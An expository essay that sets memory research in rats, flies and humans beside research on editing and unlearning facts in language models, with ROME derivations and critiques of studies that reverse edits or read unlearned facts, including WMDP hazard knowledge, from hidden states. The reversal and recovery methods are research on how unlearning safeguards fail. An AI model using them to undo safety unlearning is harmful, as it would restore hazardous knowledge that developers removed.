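A response can also recover because new learning strengthens a partly damaged memory. *The computational nature of memory modification* discusses rats that received anisomycin in the hippocampus after a reminder of a fear memory. They responded less the next day, but the response had returned by the sixth day. One explanation, which the article credits to Gold, is that the drug weakened the memory without eliminating it, and the rats learned something from the reminder that built it up again.

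The article proposes a different mechanism that also starts from a residual trace. No shock came during the reminder, so the rats had reason to treat it as a separate, safe situation. As time passes, the safe interpretation loses its advantage, and a rat becomes more likely to treat a new test as the original dangerous situation. On either account, the behaviour came back although part of the stored memory had gone. Full recovery on a test therefore doesn't rule out partial loss in storage, especially if the test only measures whether the animal freezes.

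A reminder can even create a false memory. AlphaGalileo's *Forgotten memories can leave silent traces in the brain*, a press release, describes an experiment on flies that had learned to avoid an odour paired with shocks. After they had forgotten this, a reminder could bring back the avoidance. The flies had also smelled a second odour during training, without shocks. When the researchers used that odour as the reminder, the flies began to avoid it too.

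The researchers could tell the fly's true and false memories apart by their neural pathways, but not by its behaviour, because both produced avoidance. Anyone who claims that a cue has recovered a memory therefore needs to test a wrong cue as well, as Liu and colleagues did when they stimulated cells labelled in the wrong place.

### Why a failed recovery proves less

The book chapter *Forgetting* uses "strong form of forgetting" for total erasure, after which no technique could bring the memory back. An experimenter can try only some techniques, and those can fail for other reasons. In mice whose memory was intact, stimulation with light has failed because it reached the wrong cells or used the wrong pulse rate. A well-controlled recovery is therefore good evidence that some of the memory survived, but a failure to recover it is weaker evidence that none did.

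Bayes' rule gives the size of this difference. It updates the odds that a memory survived as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{stored}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{lost}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{stored})}{P(\text{lost})} \times \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{stored})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{lost})}$$

Suppose light brings back 60 percent of surviving memories and gives a false recovery in 5 percent of cases where the memory is gone. A recovery then multiplies the odds of survival by 0.60/0.05, or 12. A failed attempt multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, so someone who began at even odds should now think loss about 2.4 times as likely as survival. With the same rate of false recoveries, a failed attempt would be as strong evidence as a recovery only if light brought back 95 percent of surviving memories.

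Repeating a failed stimulation test helps only if the failures have separate causes. Three independent failures would raise the odds that the memory is lost to about 13 to 1, but three failures from stimulating the same wrong cells are hardly better evidence than one.

Finding the physical trace gone would be a more direct way to prove loss, but that requires agreement on what the trace is. Mice given anisomycin lacked the stronger synapses and extra spines but kept the connections between engram cells. Whether these results show that the drug prevented storage depends on whether one thinks memories consist of strengthened synapses or of connections.

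When Nader invited researchers to contribute to a special issue on amnesia in 2006, he asked those who attributed amnesia to retrieval failure whether any result could refute their view. He asked those who attributed it to storage failure whether anyone could prove by experiment that a memory was absent.

### The case for retrieval failure

In *Retrieval failure versus memory loss in experimental amnesia*, their response to Nader's invitation, the psychologists Miller and Matzel (2006) traced at least 40 years of argument to unclear definitions combined with real theoretical differences. The problem of the address is a good example of a disagreement over definitions. Two researchers can agree that a mouse has kept the link from its engram cells to fear and lost the link from the box to those cells, and still disagree about whether to call this a loss of memory.

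Miller and Matzel also made an empirical claim, that synapses store information within milliseconds. If they are right, an injection given after training is too late to stop the initial storage and can only disrupt what happens later. Tonegawa's group said the connection pattern forms in the first few minutes after an event, which would give a drug more time to interfere. Despite their argument about timing, Miller and Matzel claimed only that experimental amnesia reflects a retrieval deficit "at least in part".

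*Rethinking Memory Impairments*, by Alfei, Miller and colleagues, goes further, concluding that suitable conditions can reverse most, if not all, of the deficits caused by amnesia-inducing treatments given after training or after a memory has been reactivated. Miller and Ryan both contributed to the review, so it combines decades of behavioural research on reminders with the newer work using light.

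The main strength of the evidence is that several different methods have recovered memories. Light selects which cells to activate, reminders may teach something new and drugs may alter mood, but no single one of these flaws could explain recovery by all three methods. Each result could still have its own flaw, and a recovery shows only that some of the memory survived in that experiment, so "most" is a much safer conclusion than "all". The evidence also comes from amnesia that experimenters caused on purpose, which may not be a good guide to ordinary forgetting.

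### Evidence from people

Researchers cannot label and stimulate the cells of a forgotten memory in healthy people, so they look for its traces with brain scanners. A University of Bern team did this in *Neural Traces of Forgotten Memories Persist in Humans and are Behaviorally Relevant* and concluded that forgotten memories persist. Forty young adults saw 96 faces, each paired once with an object. Half an hour later and again after 24 hours, they saw each face and said whether its object had been organic, such as a kiwi, or inorganic, such as a stapler. They also said whether they were sure, unsure or guessing. The team counted guesses as forgotten memories.

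The share of guesses rose from 40 to 51 percent overnight. Guesses were no better than chance at either half an hour (50.1 percent correct) or 24 hours (49.4 percent). The participants then saw each face again with two objects, the original and one that had belonged to another face. Sure answers rose from 22 to 45 percent, so a better cue had made many memories accessible again. Even when participants still said they were guessing, they chose correctly 57.5 percent of the time, as would be expected if they had usable information on about 15 percent of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest. The team acknowledged that some of this above-chance accuracy may have been priming, an unconscious effect of having seen the items together.

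The main evidence for surviving engrams comes from the scans. In the 20 people whose scans covered only the hippocampus and its surroundings, part of the right hippocampus was more active during correct guesses than incorrect ones. Its activity also correlated with guessing accuracy, at 0.72 after half an hour and 0.70 after a day.

But if accuracy on that test was exactly at chance, most correct guesses were probably lucky. The differences between people also look like luck. Each person made about 49 guesses on the second day, and 49 coin tosses would give scores with a standard deviation of about 7.1 percentage points, which matches the 7.1 observed across the 40 participants. A correlation between brain activity and such scores is hard to interpret as a sign of memory.

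The journal eLife published the preprint with an assessment that questioned its "incomplete statistical analyses". One reviewer noted that the hippocampal result did not appear in the other 20 participants, whose scans covered the whole brain, and that most of the reported findings were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other reviewer suspected circular reasoning, because the team had used correct and incorrect guesses to find the activity and then correlated that activity with guessing accuracy.

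The sceptical reviewer also thought that the "forgotten" pairs were probably weak memories, which people could recognise but not recall. The journal's page for *Neural Traces of Forgotten Memories Persist in Humans and are Behaviorally Relevant* lists Tomás Ryan as the editor in charge of the reviews, and his own experiments support the idea that engrams survive forgetting. The best evidence in the study is the improvement with a second cue, which Tulving and Pearlstone had already shown without brain scans.

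The human evidence for real loss is also indirect. Meyer and Benoit (2022), in *Suppression weakens unwanted memories via a sustained reduction of neural reactivation*, had people repeatedly push unpleasant memories out of mind. When the memories came up later, the brain activity linked to them was weaker. Meyer and Benoit think suppression damages the memory's representation. However, activity would also be weaker if the cue reactivated an intact trace less effectively.

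*Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* tries to separate the two explanations by testing which brain connections predict how fast a person forgets. Thirty-three students spent 12 minutes learning the English meanings of Swahili words. A mathematical model estimated each student's speed of forgetting from their errors and response times. The researchers compared these speeds with brain scans taken at rest 6 to 12 months earlier.

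They focused on the default mode network, a group of regions, including the hippocampus, active when the brain is at rest. If forgetting is a storage failure, its speed should depend on connections between this network and the sensory areas that helped form the memory. If it is a retrieval failure, connections with the frontal and parietal regions that control deliberate recall should matter more.

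An algorithm selected eight connections as the best predictors, and none of them involved the regions that the researchers had assigned to retrieval. Predictions based on these connections correlated with the students' actual speeds at 0.77. The correlation fell to 0.59 when the researchers predicted each student's speed using weights fitted to the other 32. Even this figure is probably too high, because the algorithm had selected the eight connections using data from all 33 students.

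The method also assumes part of its answer. Its model describes forgetting as the decay of traces, so a slow response would count as decay even if the memory were intact and only harder to reach. Stronger connections also mostly went with faster forgetting, which is odd if those connections help to maintain memories. The researchers suggest that people with stronger connections may form shallower memories, in which case the fast forgetters would have had less in storage from the start.

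## What editing a fact does to a model's weights

Neuroscientists have to infer what anisomycin does to a memory from spines, synapses and behaviour. A knowledge edit is easier to study because the change is fully known. ROME adds one term to one weight matrix, and a few lines of algebra give that term exactly. The same algebra shows what happens to the old fact in that matrix, which narrows down where that fact could have come from if it is later recovered.

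### The matrix as a lookup table

The MLP in each layer has two weight matrices. The first helps turn a token's hidden state into a vector $k$. The second, $W$, turns $k$ into the output $Wk$, which the MLP adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a lookup table, in which $k$ is a *key* that identifies the subject and $Wk$ is the *value* the table returns for it.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" uses a method called causal tracing to choose where ROME edits. The method adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, then restores parts of the undisturbed computation to see which ones make the right answer more likely. On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring middle layers at the last token of the name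 raised it to 15.0 percent, but restoring a single layer's MLP output had almost no effect. Several layers therefore seem to contribute to recalling a fact, although ROME changes only one.

To make a model say the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME computes a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a new value $v_*$. It gets the key by averaging $k$ at the last token of the name over 50 short random lead-ins. It finds the value by searching for an MLP output that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

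### Deriving the update

The matrix already holds many other pairs. Put their keys in the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values in the columns of $V$. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that

$$W K K^T = V K^T.$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should fit the old pairs as well as it can while returning exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$:

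$$\text{minimise } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T.$$

Subtracting the first equation from this one, and writing $C$ for $KK^T$, leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Since $C$ is symmetric,

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

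Substituting $\hat W$ into the constraint gives the formula for $\Lambda$. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a *rank-one* matrix, and the column is proportional to the new value minus the old one. ROME estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text. The inverse, $C^{-1}$, shifts the change away from directions that many other keys share.

A small example shows what happens to the old value. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2×2 identity matrix, with $k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = (0,1)$. The old value is $Wk_* = (1,0)$, so $\Lambda = (-1,1)$ and

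$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, as intended, and the key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$. Any key $(a,b)$ returns $(0,a+b)$, so no key can produce the old value.

No one can work out the old value from the edited matrix either. If the first column of $W$ had been $(p,q)$ instead of $(1,0)$, the old value would have been $(p,q)$. ROME would have produced the same $\hat W$ whatever $p$ and $q$ were, so the edit is a storage failure within this matrix.

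If the model still gives the old answer after such an edit, the answer must come from other layers, or someone must have found and removed the added term. Removing the term exactly requires knowing it, and anyone who knows it already has the missing information, because $\Lambda$ contains the old value with a minus sign. A developer who kept the original weights can find the term by subtracting them from the edited weights, while someone with only the edited model has to approximate it.

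The example erases more of the old value than a real edit does. ROME changes the matrix's response only along the direction $u = C^{-1}k_*$, so the output for any key at right angles to $u$ stays the same. In the example, $u$ and $k_*$ are the same vector, so the edit erases the whole old value. In a real model, $C$ is not the identity, and $u$ and $k_*$ point in different directions. The edited matrix therefore keeps its original response to the part of $k_*$ at right angles to $u$, which preserves some of the old value.

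### What the edit leaves alone

There is some evidence that much of a fact learned in the original training is stored outside the layer that an edit changes. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts lasted better when later training changed layers far from the edit. How well facts from the original training lasted depended less on which layers changed. The proposed explanation is that an edited fact is stored in the edited layer, while an ordinary fact is spread over several.

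ROME also leaves the reverse of the edited fact unchanged. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, can make about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. It spreads them over several layers and imposes a softer condition on each matrix. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error. In the 2×2 example, giving equal weight to the old pairs and the new one produces

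$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\[2pt]\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, halfway between the old value and the new one. A matrix edited by MEMIT can therefore keep part of the old value even when $C$ is the identity.

### Removing the added term without the original weights

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, called its singular components. The term ROME adds has to be large for the model to give the new answer, so it should be among the largest components of the edited matrix. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, compared the direction of the added term's rows with that of the largest component's rows. In GPT-2 XL the cosine similarity was 0.98, where 1 would mean the same direction. In Llama 3 it was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over the few largest components.

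They then deleted the largest components and asked about the edited fact again. The method needs no training, original weights or information about the edit. They counted an attempt as successful if the model's next token matched the unedited model's. On 310 single ROME edits, the best settings succeeded 94 percent of the time on GPT-2 XL, 80 percent on GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63 percent on Qwen2.5.

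Deletion cannot supply an answer, because it adds nothing to the model. Whatever came back was already in the edited weights. It could have come from the other layers or from the surviving part of the old value, and the success rate does not separate the two. (In the 2×2 example, deleting the largest component would leave a matrix of zeros.)

The method removed edits more often than it restored old outputs. On Llama 3, with 15 components deleted, 80 percent of outputs matched the original model and 6 percent still matched the edit, so about 14 percent matched neither. Ordinary retraining can also remove an edit without restoring the old answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) gives the example of a model that was edited to answer "Philadelphia" instead of "Paris" and answered "London" after further training.

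A repaired model can also match the original model without recovering a fact. Youssef and colleagues list an edit that put the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in Glasgow, and after deletion the model output Athens again. But they also list the prompt "Last Comic Standing was released on", which the original model continued with "DVD in the US on". The repaired model did the same, which counts as a success although neither model named a television network. A better test of storage would start with facts that the original model got right and count how many return.

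Deleting whole components removes every edit in the matrix, including the ones a developer wants to keep. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits and tried to reverse 50. They kept the largest components but gave each entry in those components' vectors a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the entry. They trained the gates on prompts about the 50 chosen facts to match the output of the edited model with its largest components deleted.

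After reversal of ROME edits from CounterFact, the next token matched the unedited model's for 96 percent of the chosen facts on GPT-2 XL, 84 percent on Mistral-7B and 76 percent on Llama 3. For MEMIT, the figures were 82, 62 and 59 percent. Before reversal, the edited models had matched 21 to 47 percent of the time across the same settings. With ROME, 74 to 90 percent of the other 50 edits remained.

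Trained gates could in principle store answers, since Jiang and colleagues measured these figures on the same prompts they had used for training. In a separate test on the original editing prompts, which worded the same facts differently, the gated models still matched the unedited model much more often than the edited models did. Jiang and colleagues also wrote the target's outputs back into the model with AlphaEdit, another editing method. On the ROME edits, the resulting models matched the unedited model 85, 81 and 76 percent of the time, not far behind the gates, so a high score is possible without uncovering an old trace.

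The gates are still informative because Jiang and colleagues trained them without using the old answers or the original model. The training target came from the edited weights with parts removed, so any old answer the gates learned was one that the edited model could still produce. This is the same evidence for survival as in the deletion experiment, and the gates mainly add the ability to choose which edits to undo.

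### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits to CounterFact facts from ten relations and trained a single *mask* on all the resulting matrices. The mask assigns a one or a zero to each weight in the edited matrix, and a zero switches that weight off. The training rewarded the old answer over the new one, kept outputs close to the original model's and penalised switching off more than 10 percent of the weights.

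They then applied the same mask to 1,700 held-out edits. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once for training and another 1,000 for testing, and masked only the last of the edited layers. The table gives the share of weights the mask switched off in that layer. "Old above new" means the old answer became more probable than the new one, and "top token restored" means the most probable next token matched the original model's.

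| Method | Model | Weights switched off | Old above new, training edits | Old above new, held-out edits | Top token restored, held-out edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
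| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the old answer was more probable than the new one in at most 7 percent of cases. On GPT-2 XL, ROME edits had raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5. The mask lowered it to 25.7, so its effect on the answers did not come from damaging the model.

The mask, unlike deletion, was trained on old answers, so it might have stored them. The held-out edits are evidence against this, because nearly every edit concerned a different subject and the same mask was used for all of them. If no training edit mentioned Pierre Curie, for example, the mask cannot have stored that his field was physics, so that link has to come from the model.

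The mask could still have learned which answers are common. The 3,000 training edits had only 236 different old answers, and the 1,700 held-out edits had 204, with both sets drawn from the same ten relations. A mask that made frequent answers more probable would score well without any information about the subject. This mask had some room to do that because it was mostly removing parts of the original matrix; only 18 percent of the weights it switched off were among those that ROME had changed most.

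Holmov and colleagues therefore tried 1,000 ROME edits from ten relations absent from the mask's training. The old answer came out ahead in 77 percent of cases on GPT-2 XL and 59 percent on Llama 3.2. The GPT-2 XL result is strong evidence against memorised answers, since it is close to the 82 percent for relations used in training. The Llama 3.2 score fell by 20 points, so part of its earlier success probably depended on those relations.

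These figures should be judged against what a model with no trace of the fact would score. The test compares only the probabilities of two answers, so a model passes even if it gives the old answer a probability of 0.002 and the other 0.001. If the two answers were equally plausible, a model with no information about the subject would pass half the time. It would pass more often if true answers tended to be more common than false ones, so 59 percent is hard to interpret.

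Another problem with the criterion is that even a perfect restoration might score only about 78 percent. In Meng and colleagues' tests, unedited GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2 percent of CounterFact cases. The top-token measure is stricter, but it has the same weakness as the deletion experiment, because the original model's top token was often not an answer.

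### How the edit drowns out the old fact

To look for the mechanism, Holmov and colleagues also divided each layer's contribution to an answer into an MLP part and an attention part. They used the logit lens, which turns intermediate hidden states into next-token scores. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's MLP contribution about 35 times, from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention in later layers then added much more support for the new answer. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer changed only modestly, but attention contributions jumped in layers 19 to 21.

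The later MLPs followed broadly the same course as in the unedited model. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask, the attention spikes shrank or disappeared and the later MLPs returned close to their original course. They concluded that an edit works by "overattention", in which later layers attend too strongly to an oversized signal, suppressing the old fact without erasing it.

This fits the derivation if "without erasing it" refers to the model as a whole. ROME overwrites at least part of the old value in the edited matrix. The role of attention is less certain. The mask acts on the edited layer, before the attention spikes occur, so a weaker signal would reduce the spikes whether or not the edit depends on them. A direct test would leave the edited matrix unchanged and hold the later attention at its original level.

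Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, and editing success fell from 98 to 38 percent. They took this to mean that edits need the masked weights, although more than a third of the edits still worked without them. Repeating the test with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the fall comes from losing those particular weights rather than any tenth of the matrix.

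### Recovery through a learned prompt

MEMENTO, a method from *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), changes only the input, whereas deletion, gates and masks all change the weights. It learns a prefix of 16 vectors that goes before the question. The vectors have the same form as those for ordinary tokens but don't have to correspond to any words.

Baser and colleagues trained each prefix on 1,000 edited facts, using the old answers and the recorded outputs of the unedited model, and tested it on 1,000 others. With the prefix, the edited model's next token matched the unedited model's in 80.1 percent of cases, averaged over three models and five editing methods. The rate was 73.1 percent with the shared mask and 49.0 percent with a prefix made of 16 ordinary text tokens, which anyone could type in front of a question.

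The argument from held-out facts also applies here. Every question uses the same prefix, so the prefix cannot contain the old answer for a subject that was absent from its training data. It could bias the model towards common answers, or towards names in general instead of phrases such as "the same team that".

Prefixes learned on edited models improved the answers of models that had never been edited, which suggests that the prefix has some general effect of this kind. The share of answers that a language model judged correct rose from 35.8 to 55.1 percent, and the share that began with the expected words rose from 21.1 to 50.9 percent. These models had no edit to undo, so the prefix must have improved their answers in some other way.

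The prefix may be bringing out facts that the models had encoded but could not ordinarily recall, like those that Calderon and colleagues found in untouched models. It may also be improving the models' guesses. Testing the same prefix on invented subjects, whose answers no model could have learned, would help to separate these two explanations.

The results on unedited models are also hard to reconcile with the recovery rate. On unedited Llama 3, the prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of answers that began with the expected words from 29.1 to 71.8 percent, so it must have changed the beginning of at least 42.7 percent of answers. Yet on the edited version, the prefix reportedly restored the unedited model's usual next token 84 percent of the time. Perhaps the two tests used different facts.

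Part of MEMENTO's effect comes from weakening the edit. In the ROME formula, the added term contributes $\Lambda\,(u^T k)$ to the output for a key $k$, so a prompt that changes the key can shrink the contribution without changing the weights. MEMIT's update also depends on the key. Baser and colleagues found that the prefix reduced the contribution of MEMIT's update by 82 percent on GPT-2 XL, 87 percent on GPT-J and 64 percent on Llama 3.

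The reduction was about as large for facts that did not come back as for those that did, so weakening the edit was not enough to restore every old answer. Some of the missing answers may have depended on the part of the matrix that the edit overwrote, while others may still be in the model but need a different prompt.

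## Probes that read forgotten facts from hidden states

A *probe* is a small decoder that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's hidden states, whatever the model outputs. Unlike the methods that recovered edited facts, a probe changes neither the model's weights nor its input. If a probe can read a fact that the model no longer states, the fact may have survived in the model. It may also have come from the probe's own training or from the prompt, so what the result shows depends heavily on the controls.

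### Training and testing a linear probe

*LUMOS* (2026) uses a typical recipe. Each question appears twice, once followed by a correct answer and once by a wrong one. The model reads the text, and the researchers record the hidden state $h$ of the last token at every layer. A linear probe turns $h$ into a probability that the answer is correct:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

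Here $w$ is a vector as long as $h$, and $b$ is a single number. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only $w$ and $b$, to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probe is called linear because it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so it can only read information that lies along one direction.

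The researchers train one probe per layer, pick the best layer using a set of development questions, and test that layer's probe on other questions. A common score is the *AUC*, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The final measure in *LUMOS* averages the probe's output over correct answers only, which is riskier because a probe that rated every answer highly would also score well.

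### Decoded, used and stored

A successful probe might support three different claims:

- The information can be *decoded*, meaning that some function of the hidden states predicts it.
- The model *uses* the information, so that changing it would change the output.
- The model *stored* the information, so that it came from the weights and not from the prompt.

Only the last claim is about storage, but a probe's accuracy is direct evidence only for the first.

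*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes information that a probe could decode before the model could use it. The task was to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. Early in Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could tell singular subjects from plural ones almost perfectly, while the model's verb choices were still at chance. The probe and the model's output matrix read the hidden state along different directions. The subject was in the prompt, so the model did not have to remember it.

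To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers alter the hidden state and watch the output. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a probe to distinguish texts that the small model Pythia-70M had memorised from texts it had not. They then removed the part of the hidden state that lay along the probe's direction $\hat w$ (scaled to length 1):

$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

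The probe's signal at that layer mostly disappeared, but the model still recited the texts, and the probability of each token fell by at most about 11 percent. Recitation may rely on something else entirely, or on copies of the same information in other directions. The second explanation is possible because later layers partly rebuilt the signal.

### How a probe can succeed when nothing is stored

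Suppose the hidden state for author A is $(1,0)$ and the one for author B is $(0,1)$. A was born in Kuwait and B was not. A probe with $w=(1,-1)$ and $b=0$ labels both correctly. If someone swaps the labels, $w=(-1,1)$ fits just as well. The hidden states only distinguish the two authors, so the probe got the birthplaces from its training labels. This problem is worse with real hidden states. With 2,048 numbers in each, a linear probe can generally fit any labels for 320 examples. The remedy, as with the masks for edited models, is to test the probe on held-out facts.

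A probe tested on held-out facts can still succeed by inferring the answer from the prompt. Suppose the question is where an invented author called Tanaka was born. A probe trained on other authors could learn that Japanese surnames go with Japanese cities, and it would then be right about Tanaka even in a model that had never read about this author. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes on the earliest layers could identify the input token with high accuracy, so a probe on those layers could use the surname.

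Some giveaways, such as prompt length, are harder to notice. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe used the hidden state from before the model had written anything to predict whether the model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the researchers also tried removing the linear effect of length from the hidden states before training the probe.

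### Random labels and unknown items

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the standard check on a probe that learns the answers itself. They gave each word a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained a second probe on those labels. Since the labels had nothing to do with language, the probe could only learn them by memorising. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

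$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

In one of their comparisons, probes identified parts of speech about equally well from random representations and from a layer of ELMo, an early language model, but selectivity was much higher for ELMo.

Two papers criticise this measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to such a control task is a lookup table, so it is an odd comparison for a real linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the representations came from a randomly initialised model, so the control reflects the representations as well as the probe's capacity.

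Shuffling the labels can detect a probe that memorises, but it can't show whether a probe is reading the model's memory or clues in the prompt, which is a more serious problem for forgotten facts. Shuffling breaks the labels' connection with both. A probe that relies on surnames in the prompt will therefore do well on the real labels and fall to chance on shuffled ones, just as a probe that reads the model's memory would.

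Testing whether a probe detects stored knowledge requires similar items that the model never knew. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) trained probes to separate questions a model knew from questions it got wrong in all eight attempts. The AUC was 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.923 and 0.890 for two Gemma 4 models. Question length alone gave an AUC of at most 0.58 and subject popularity at most 0.60, so neither explains much of the result. However, the probe detects only whether the model knows an answer, not what the answer is.

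Unknown items are also an imperfect baseline, because a question's wording can affect whether a model gets it right. Questions that hint at the right answer tend to end up among the known items, and misleading ones among the unknown. A probe that read only the wording could then score high on known items and low on unknown ones. Asking the same questions of a model that never learned the answers avoids this problem, when such a model exists.

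### Early results on unlearned models

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, probed "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On easy two-option trivia questions, linear probes found the right answer as often in this model as in the original. The model's own answers were also nearly as accurate as the original's, so it could still access much of this knowledge without a probe.

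Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, trained Llama 2 on random answers to 21 tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Linear probes could still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before this training, even on tasks where the model's own answers had become close to random. The tasks tested skills rather than facts, and the probes were trained on correct labels. Neither study probed a model that had never learned the material, so neither could show how much of a probe's accuracy came from memory.

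### A decoder that writes out the answer

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no probe with one that generates text. For each layer, they copied the model's output matrix, which produces the next-token scores, and trained the copy to produce the forget-set answers from that layer's hidden states. (The logit lens uses the same matrix without further training.) They trained each copy on 80 percent of the forget set's question-and-answer pairs and tested it on the rest.

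Part of the motivation is mathematical. Suppose the output matrix $W$ has some direction $z$ with $Wz=0$. Then

$$W(h+z) = Wh,$$

and the model's output is the same whether or not $z$ is present in the hidden state. A model could therefore hide a fact from its own output matrix and leave it readable by another decoder. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a more general theorem, which puts a lower limit on the information about the answer in the hidden state and an upper limit on the information in the output. The two limits are not quite comparable. The one for the output takes the prompt as given and the one for the hidden state does not, so anything the prompt gives away counts as information in the hidden state. In any case the theorem proves only that the separation is possible, and the experiments have to establish whether unlearning produces it.

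Reisizadeh and colleagues tested models on TOFU, on MUSE, which consists of news articles and questions about them, and on the biology questions from WMDP, which asks about hazardous knowledge. The WMDP questions are normally multiple choice, but they had the models write out answers, which another language model graded from 1 to 4.

On all three benchmarks, decoders at several layers recovered more information than the unlearned models gave in their own answers. One MUSE question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005.

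The most surprising result was that the generative decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from the NPO model. RMU had looked like the best unlearning method on the multiple-choice version of WMDP, where accuracy was 31 percent after RMU and 42 percent after NPO, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Earlier linear probes had also found little in RMU models.

It is hard to say how much of this is memory, because Reisizadeh and colleagues report no decoder trained on random labels and none trained on a model that never learned the facts. Without either, at least three other explanations are open:

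- The decoder may have learned about the same authors in training. A random split of the TOFU questions would put about 16 of each author's 20 in the training part, and one answer about an author often hints at another. The decoder also has plenty of room to memorise: the output matrix of Llama 3.2 1B, the model they used for TOFU, has about 263 million entries.
- The model may know the answer from elsewhere. John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in 2005, which newspapers reported widely, so a model that had never read the article could still guess the year of the stag party.
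- The decoder may have repaired the model's prose. One MUSE test measures how much of an article's wording a model reproduces, and NPO cut the score from 56.3 to 0.3. Any sensible continuation shares some words with the original, so a score that close to zero suggests broken output. A decoder that merely restored ordinary news prose would raise it.

These problems affect the comparison between RMU and NPO less, because both models' decoders were trained the same way. The answers were easier to produce from the RMU model's hidden states. This could be because knowledge survived in them, or because NPO did more general damage.

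### Image classifiers retrained without a class

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared unlearned networks with one retrained without the forgotten class, a kind of reference that was missing for the MUSE and TOFU decoders. They made small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain, forget airplanes, one of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 image set. They then froze each network, trained a new linear layer on all ten original labels, and measured how often it recognised airplanes. The table compares seven unlearning methods with the original network and the retrained one.

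| Network | Airplanes, own output | Airplanes, probe | Other classes, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0.0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 49.4% | 85.2% |
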